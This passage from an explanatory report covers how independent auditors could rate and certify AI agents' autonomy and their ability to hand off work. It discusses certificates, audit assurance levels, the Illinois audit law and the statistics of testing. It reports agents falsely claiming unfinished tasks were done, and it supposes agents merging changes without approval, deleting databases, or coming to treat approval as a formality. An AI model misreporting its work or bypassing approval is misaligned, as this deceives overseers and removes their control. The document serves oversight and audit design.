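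The evidence for this rating is stronger than it would be for a higher one. A few clear cases in which an agent should have handed over but carried on are enough to show that it doesn't hand over reliably, whereas showing that it does would take a large and varied sample of situations, including unfamiliar ones. The study can't provide the failure rate in ordinary use, because it is a collection of cases, some of which the researchers deliberately provoked. Twenty people looking hard for failures could find several striking ones even in an agent that handed over correctly 95% of the time.

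The records support L2 well as a description of what the agents did, but only weakly as a claim about what they lacked internally. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a self-model. But an agent might have information about its limits and ignore it, because its training rewarded finishing jobs or because its scaffold gave it no clear way to call its owner. That agent would leave the same record of missed handovers as one without a self-model, and telling them apart would take an experiment or an inspection of the model.

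In several cases, the agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. A rater of work records who relied on these messages would have credited the agents with jobs they never completed. The software company should therefore compare what its coding agent writes with the automatic log, starting with the jobs that the agent describes as finished.

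## Independent audits of a stated level

The software company can compare its coding agent's messages with its own logs, but a bank that wants to buy the agent can't. If the company advertises the agent as "L4", or promises that it "knows its limits", the bank must trust the company or rely on an outside auditor. An auditor today can credibly certify little more than that one version of the agent, with particular tools and settings, behaved in a certain way in a stated set of tests, and that the documents she saw were consistent with this. Whether her findings establish a level depends on how the scale defines that level.

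### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level, on their scale of five user roles, at which an agent with a given model, prompts and tools may operate in a given environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent failed them, the developer could revise the agent or the case and reapply.

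Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them avoid combinations that can't work, such as a team of only L1 agents that all wait for instructions.

The words "no higher" make a certificate useful for safety, but they are hard to support. To certify the coding agent at L4, the issuer has to show that the agent doesn't merge consequential changes without approval. If the agent's account can't merge without an engineer's approval, the issuer can establish this by checking access rights. If the agent is only instructed to wait, the issuer has to rely on trials, which may miss a rare unapproved merge.

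Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through assisted evaluation, which adds help in rounds to identify the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The user who helps can be a person or another AI agent, and keeps a log of the help given. Rating an agent at L1 would take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the tester expects. They sketch the procedure but report no trial of it.

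The result would depend on the required success rate and the user's skill. Suppose the coding agent gets half of its changes right and the issuer requires 80%. The agent fails the first round. In the second, an engineer approves or rejects each change, and the agent tries again after a rejection. If she catches every bad change and each new attempt has an independent 50% chance, the agent succeeds within three attempts on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of jobs and is rated L4. With an engineer who couldn't tell good changes from bad ones, the success rate would stay at 50%, and the agent would need another round with more help. If the issuer required only 50%, the same agent would pass the first round and be rated L5.

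The test also measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to show how independently it acts. An agent that needs approvals to succeed may still go ahead without them. If the coding agent merged all its bad changes in the first round without asking anyone, it would have acted with complete independence but would still be rated below L5. An issuer would need to record when the agent asks for help as well as how much it needs.

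### Levels that grade the audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes external audits of AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These grade how much confidence an audit deserves and do not by themselves indicate how autonomous or safe a system is. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

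| Level | What the auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through its interface, plus some internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
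| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews, for months | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
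| AAL-4, very high | Weights, training data and hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

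The bank could use the same scale to ask how closely someone has checked the coding agent's L4 rating. At AAL-1, an auditor would read the rule that an engineer approves every merge, try the agent and largely take the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, she would also examine approval records and ask engineers what they do when they are busy, which would make her much more likely to discover that they approve everything unread. A serious search for a self-model needs full white-box access, which begins at AAL-3.

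An audit can also fail when auditors test one part of a system in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. An auditor would make this error if she certified the coding agent after testing only the rented model behind it, without the company's tools and approval settings.

Even a thorough auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company chooses her, pays her and may hire her again. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. They also want the industry to move towards paying auditors in ways that don't rely on the audited company. Certificates would have the same problem, particularly if several issuers competed for developers' business.

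### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but don't require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

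DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the Act about its published safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what that framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The list doesn't include a level of autonomy or self-awareness, so an auditor would probably examine one only if the developer had made it part of its framework. The software company in the example rents its model and isn't a frontier developer, so the Act wouldn't require an audit of its coding agent.

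### Replacing inner properties with checkable ones

Three frameworks from 2026 offer auditors more to work with than "has a self-model". Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at ExxonMobil, give each system two ratings. Its capability level runs from C1, for tools that return a result when called, to C5, for systems that can run whole operations. Its allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a person carries out the task by calling the agent, to A5, where people only set policies. Capability sets an upper limit on allowed autonomy, and the organisation then chooses a level whose risks it can accept. (Confusingly, they also abbreviate "allowed autonomy level" to AAL.)

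Advanced coding agents are one of their examples of C4. With its approval step on, the company's coding agent would fit A3, where people supervise and approve actions. Switching the approval step off would move it towards A4 but leave its capability at C4. An auditor could check the A rating from settings and logs.

The C rating is harder to check. Zheng and colleagues want their levels to rest on observable behaviour, but they put a market forecast from a time-series model at C1 and a forecast from an agent that also "reasons" over business knowledge at C2. The model and the agent could produce the same forecast, and an auditor would then have to look at how each program works to tell them apart.

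Zheng and colleagues applied the framework to two systems their own company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other advises engineers on oil field operations. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, because a wrong decision about underground equipment can be impossible to undo. These cases show that a company can use the framework to make decisions, but not that independent raters would assign the same levels, which the paper leaves to future work.

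Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, assess an agent with twelve questions about the harm it could do, instead of asking what it is like inside. Raters score each question from 1 to 3, including how many systems the agent can reach, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data are. Even the score for "persistence", the dimension closest to internal state, depends only on whether the agent keeps no memory, remembers a session or has long-term memory, which an inspector can find out from the software.

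A single score of 3 or an autonomy rating of L5 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers. The framework also averages the scores, but under the published rules the average never changes the tier. An agent whose highest score is 2 is in the middle tier whatever its average, and any agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one score of 2 or higher.

This rule is cautious, but it makes the tier very sensitive to individual judgements. If a rater had a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, and the errors were independent, an agent that deserved no 3s would still be placed in the top tier 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). One of the framework's examples has the opposite error, a score that is too low. Liu and colleagues say transaction agents can make payments and purchases, yet give them a 1 for authority to act, which the rubric reserves for agents that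 only read or advise. The rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Correcting this one score would move the example from medium to high risk.

Liu and colleagues present these scores as illustrations for typical agents, not as assessments of specific systems. They acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and they report no test of how often raters agree.

The third framework, the AAM/5C model, has five levels. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes it for large companies' computer systems. At Level 2, a system may only recommend actions from a fixed list. At Level 3, it carries out actions of low or moderate importance and refers anything outside its permitted domain to a person. At Level 4, it can also take highly important actions within a limited domain, provided a separate component authorises each one.

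Goujon also sensibly lets an agent's claims about itself make its limits stricter but never looser. Permission to act may rest only on facts that another component has measured or signed. In Goujon's example, an agent that proposes a discount also reports how well the proposal matches the company's goals. A low or missing score lowers the maximum discount, but a high score doesn't raise it. The software company could treat its coding agent's confidence the same way, by sending changes the agent doubts to a second engineer and still requiring approval for changes it is sure about.

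The book is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no measurements. Its criteria also don't require an agent to hand off tasks inside its domain that it is going to fail, though people want this from an agent that knows its limits. If the company's policy puts the payments code outside the coding agent's domain, an auditor can check that the agent refers those jobs to an engineer. But an unusually difficult bug in the reporting code is inside the domain, so the agent can keep it even if it is going to fail.

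### Auditing "it knows its limits"

Suppose the bank wants exactly this missing part, and the company claims that its coding agent "knows its limits and hands over when it should". The auditor draws 1,000 jobs from real records, partly to make it harder for the agent to recognise a test. She notes which jobs it hands over, then has an isolated copy attempt those jobs without help, so that she can see whether it would have failed. She gets these results:

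| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Keeps | 50 | 760 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The agent hands over 150 of the 200 jobs it would have failed (75%) and 40 of the 800 it could have done (5%). It fails 50 of the 810 jobs it keeps (about 6%), compared with 20% if it had kept them all. Handing over 190 jobs at random would have caught only about 38 failures, so the agent's choices are clearly informative about which jobs it would fail.

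The auditor can compare these figures with a handover standard that she and the company agreed on in advance. With 200 failures in the sample, the 95% margin of error puts the true catch rate between roughly 69% and 81%. The observed rate of 75% would comfortably meet a standard of 65%, but not one of 70%, because the true rate could be slightly below 70%.

The certificate should also describe the jobs. If the bank's work is easier, and the agent would fail only 40 jobs in 1,000, then at the same rates it would catch 30 failures and needlessly hand over 48 of the other 960. Most of its handovers would then waste an engineer's time, even though it performed just as well on both measures.

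None of this shows that the agent has a self-model. A rival agent might never hand over jobs itself, but its developer could put a separate program in front of it that reads each job description, estimates the difficulty and sends the hardest jobs to an engineer. If the program picks out the same 190 jobs and the rival has the same strengths, the auditor will fill in an identical table, even though the rival holds no information about its own limits and the program has information only about which jobs tend to be hard.

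A filter that catches 75% of failures with 5% needless handovers would need an AUROC of at least 0.85, assuming an ordinary ROC curve. The method mentioned earlier that predicts failure from the problem statement alone reached 0.786 on its benchmark. But AUROC depends on the mix of jobs, so even a crude filter could do well if the auditor's sample consisted mostly of trivial fixes and very difficult redesigns.

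The auditor can therefore certify that the system meets the handover standard on jobs like these, which may be all the bank needs. But the company shouldn't advertise the certificate as proof that the agent knows its limits, because the auditor would have given the same certificate to the agent with the filter.

### How many clean trials are enough

The coding agent's 50 remaining failures may all be harmless, or one may have deleted a customer database. An auditor wants to see no events this serious and, if there are none, must still work out how much reassurance that provides.

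If the agent causes a disaster in a fraction p of jobs, the chance of seeing no disasters in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n:

- 300 clean trials bound the rate at about 1%.
- 3,000 clean trials bound it at about 0.1%.
- 30,000 clean trials bound it at about 0.01%.

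Even with a bound of 0.1%, a bank that gives the agent 10,000 jobs a year could have ten disasters in that time. Checking the trials is also slow. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each result, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. A single disaster also raises the bound. After one disaster in 300 trials, the auditor can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations that matter. If the auditor writes 30 jobs and makes ten slightly reworded versions of each, the agent may treat all ten alike. She then has closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound is about 10%. Similarly, if only three of her 1,000 jobs give the agent a chance to delete a database, and it deletes none, the true deletion rate in such jobs could still be as high as 63%.

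Goujon's AAM/5C model requires 30 days of logs with no unauthorised action before any agent may act, and Goujon notes that a system producing few actions would need longer. The number of relevant actions matters more than the number of days. To get enough of them, an auditor will usually have to create dangerous situations in an isolated copy of the system and then argue that the situations are realistic.

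If the agent's access rights leave it no way to delete the database, the auditor doesn't need to estimate how often it would try.

### When a rating expires

A certificate describes the system the auditor examined, but the company may change that system the following week. Suppose it replaces the rented model with a cheaper one that fails 300 of the auditor's 1,000 jobs, including the original 200. The difficulty filter reads only the job descriptions, so it hands over the same 190 jobs as before. If the new failures are spread evenly over the jobs that used to succeed, about five are among the 40 needless handovers. The filter now catches 155 of the 300 failures, or 52%, and the agent fails 145 of the 810 jobs it keeps, or 18%.

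An agent that revised its estimate of its own ability might hand over more jobs and do better. The old audit can't show whether the company's agent would do this, because the agent and the filter had the same results before the change. Repeating 200 of the jobs would probably reveal a fall from 75% to 52%. But the bound on rare disasters came from trials of the old model, and a small repeat test can't re-establish it.

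An agent's rating also needs rechecking when the agent gains new tools, because they can create situations the audit didn't cover. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations in which an agent should ask for approval. Even a perfect score on the auditor's original jobs would be no evidence of how the agent handles these situations. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, the developer has to renew the certificate whenever the agent's technical specification or environment changes, though the issuer could process minor updates faster.

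Brundage and colleagues would have each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially. They admit there is no agreement yet on which changes are material. Requiring a new audit for every corrected typo in an agent's instructions would discourage companies from fixing them, but even a one-line edit can be material if it removes the instruction to wait for approval.

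The company may not know that the rented model has changed, since its developer could update it without changing its name. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to detect this. That check wouldn't detect a change in the agent's memory, which can alter its behaviour without any software update. After engineers have approved 200 merges in a row, the agent's notes might include the sentence "approval is a formality". If the auditor tested a copy with empty notes, her results may no longer apply to the agent the bank is using. The bank could regularly reset the agent's memory to the state she tested, but the agent would then lose everything useful it had learned about the bank's code.
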